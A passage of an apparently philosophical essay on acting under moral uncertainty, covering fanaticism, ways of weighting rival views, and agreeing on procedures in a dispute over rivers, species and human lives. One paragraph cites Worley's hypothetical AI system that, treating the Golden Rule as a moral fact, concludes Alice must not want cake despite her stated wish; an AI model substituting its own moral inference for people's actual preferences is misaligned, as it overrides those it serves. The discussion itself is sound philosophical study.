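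Common ground can also give one view enormous influence. Suppose the official accepts that a human life is worth the same on every view she takes seriously, and has 1% confidence in Graber's claim that a river is worth more than a billion people. A 1% chance of losing something worth a billion lives counts as much as the certain loss of ten million, so his view will determine her choice on nearly every question about rivers. Philosophers call this kind of result *fanaticism*, though Hare uses the word in a different sense.

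She could ignore views with very low probabilities, but any cutoff seems arbitrary, and many small risks can add up to a large one. She could cap how much can be at stake, but then saving a life would count for less just because she had already saved others. Or she could adjust the scores so that every view's scores vary by the same amount across all possible options. This would prevent a view from deciding the outcome just because its numbers are bigger, but there are infinitely many possible options and no obvious way to decide how much each should count.

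Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, think that what the official ought to do depends on which moral principles are true, not on how confident she is in them. Their opponents reply that she can't act on a truth she doesn't know. But an official who takes her moral uncertainty into account may also be unsure which rule for handling it is correct, and then she needs another rule for choosing among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proof that, under fairly strong assumptions, the competing rules eventually agree as one moves up these levels of uncertainty.

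Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, considers uncertainty about whether moral facts exist. In his example, Alice wants to be the only one who eats cake, and Bob wants to be the only one who eats pie. Both could have their way. But an AI system that treats the Golden Rule as a moral fact may reason that, since Alice wants others to go without cake, she must not want any herself. Worley recommends building systems that leave open whether moral facts exist. Such a system would still need a norm for settling conflicts, which openness about moral facts does not supply.

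### Choosing how to choose

These procedures all rely on contested values, as do the rules for combining preferences. The veil of ignorance hides people's convictions from them, bargaining favors whoever loses least by walking away, and weighting views by probability requires a common scale. Someone who puts the planet first may ask why any ranking of procedures should have special standing if no ranking of outcomes does.

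One reply is that people who disagree about outcomes may agree much more about procedures. Graber and his critics could all object to a judge who owned the land in dispute, or to officials who counted the votes in secret. They need only a procedure that each side can accept for its own reasons, even if it isn't perfectly neutral. Their agreement would let them act without first settling whether H is better than P, though it would not prove that the procedure was right.

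How far this agreement extends is partly an empirical question, but surveys in which people rank nature against human beings don't measure it. There is also reason to expect less agreement in this dispute than in most, because people often accept losing a fair vote when they may win the next one, and no later vote can bring back an extinct species or a child who has starved. A rule against irreversible losses might therefore appeal to both sides, since it would protect the last tigers and the hungriest villagers, but it wouldn't settle cases where saving one meant losing the other.
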